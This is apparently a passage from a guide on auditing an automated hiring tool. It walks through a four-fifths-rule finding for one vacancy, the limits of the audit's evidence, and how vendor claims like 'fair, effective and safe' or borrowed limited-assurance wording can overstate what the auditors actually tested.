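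> We examined one supervisor vacancy between January and June, for which the employer interviewed the 188 highest-ranked of 1,000 applicants. It selected 20% of men and 17% of women, a ratio of 0.85. In our opinion, with reasonable assurance, these results met the four-fifths rule for sex. In the version 3 code that the vendor gave us, the score does not use the name and photograph fields, but we did not confirm that the employer's copy runs the same code. The log did not meet the requirement to record the software version for every ranking, because 3 of 100 entries drawn at random had no version number. We therefore can't confirm that version 3 produced every ranking. We did not assess race or disability, or whether the people selected did the job well. Our findings do not cover other vacancies, and the employer should ask for a new review if it changes the software or the number of people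 it interviews.

Up to 8% of the log entries could lack a version number, so another version might have produced up to about 80 of the rankings. The selection rates would still be right, because the auditors counted everyone the employer selected. But the evidence that those rates describe version 3 is slightly weaker than it first appears.

The auditors could strengthen the second paragraph by running some of the logged applications through the vendor's code and comparing the results with the employer's rankings.

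Now suppose the vendor's website announces:

> Independent auditors have confirmed that our hiring software is fair, effective and safe.

The auditors tested one measure of fairness for one vacancy, so their findings do not support calling the system "effective" or "safe".

A more cautious sentence could mislead them more easily:

> Nothing came to the auditors' attention to suggest that the tool treats any applicant unfairly.

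This uses the wording of limited assurance for a question the auditors never investigated. It might be literally true, because they did not look at how the tool ranks people with gaps in their employment history or people who use screen-reading software. An accountant could use the same wording only after planning and doing work that had a meaningful chance of finding such problems.
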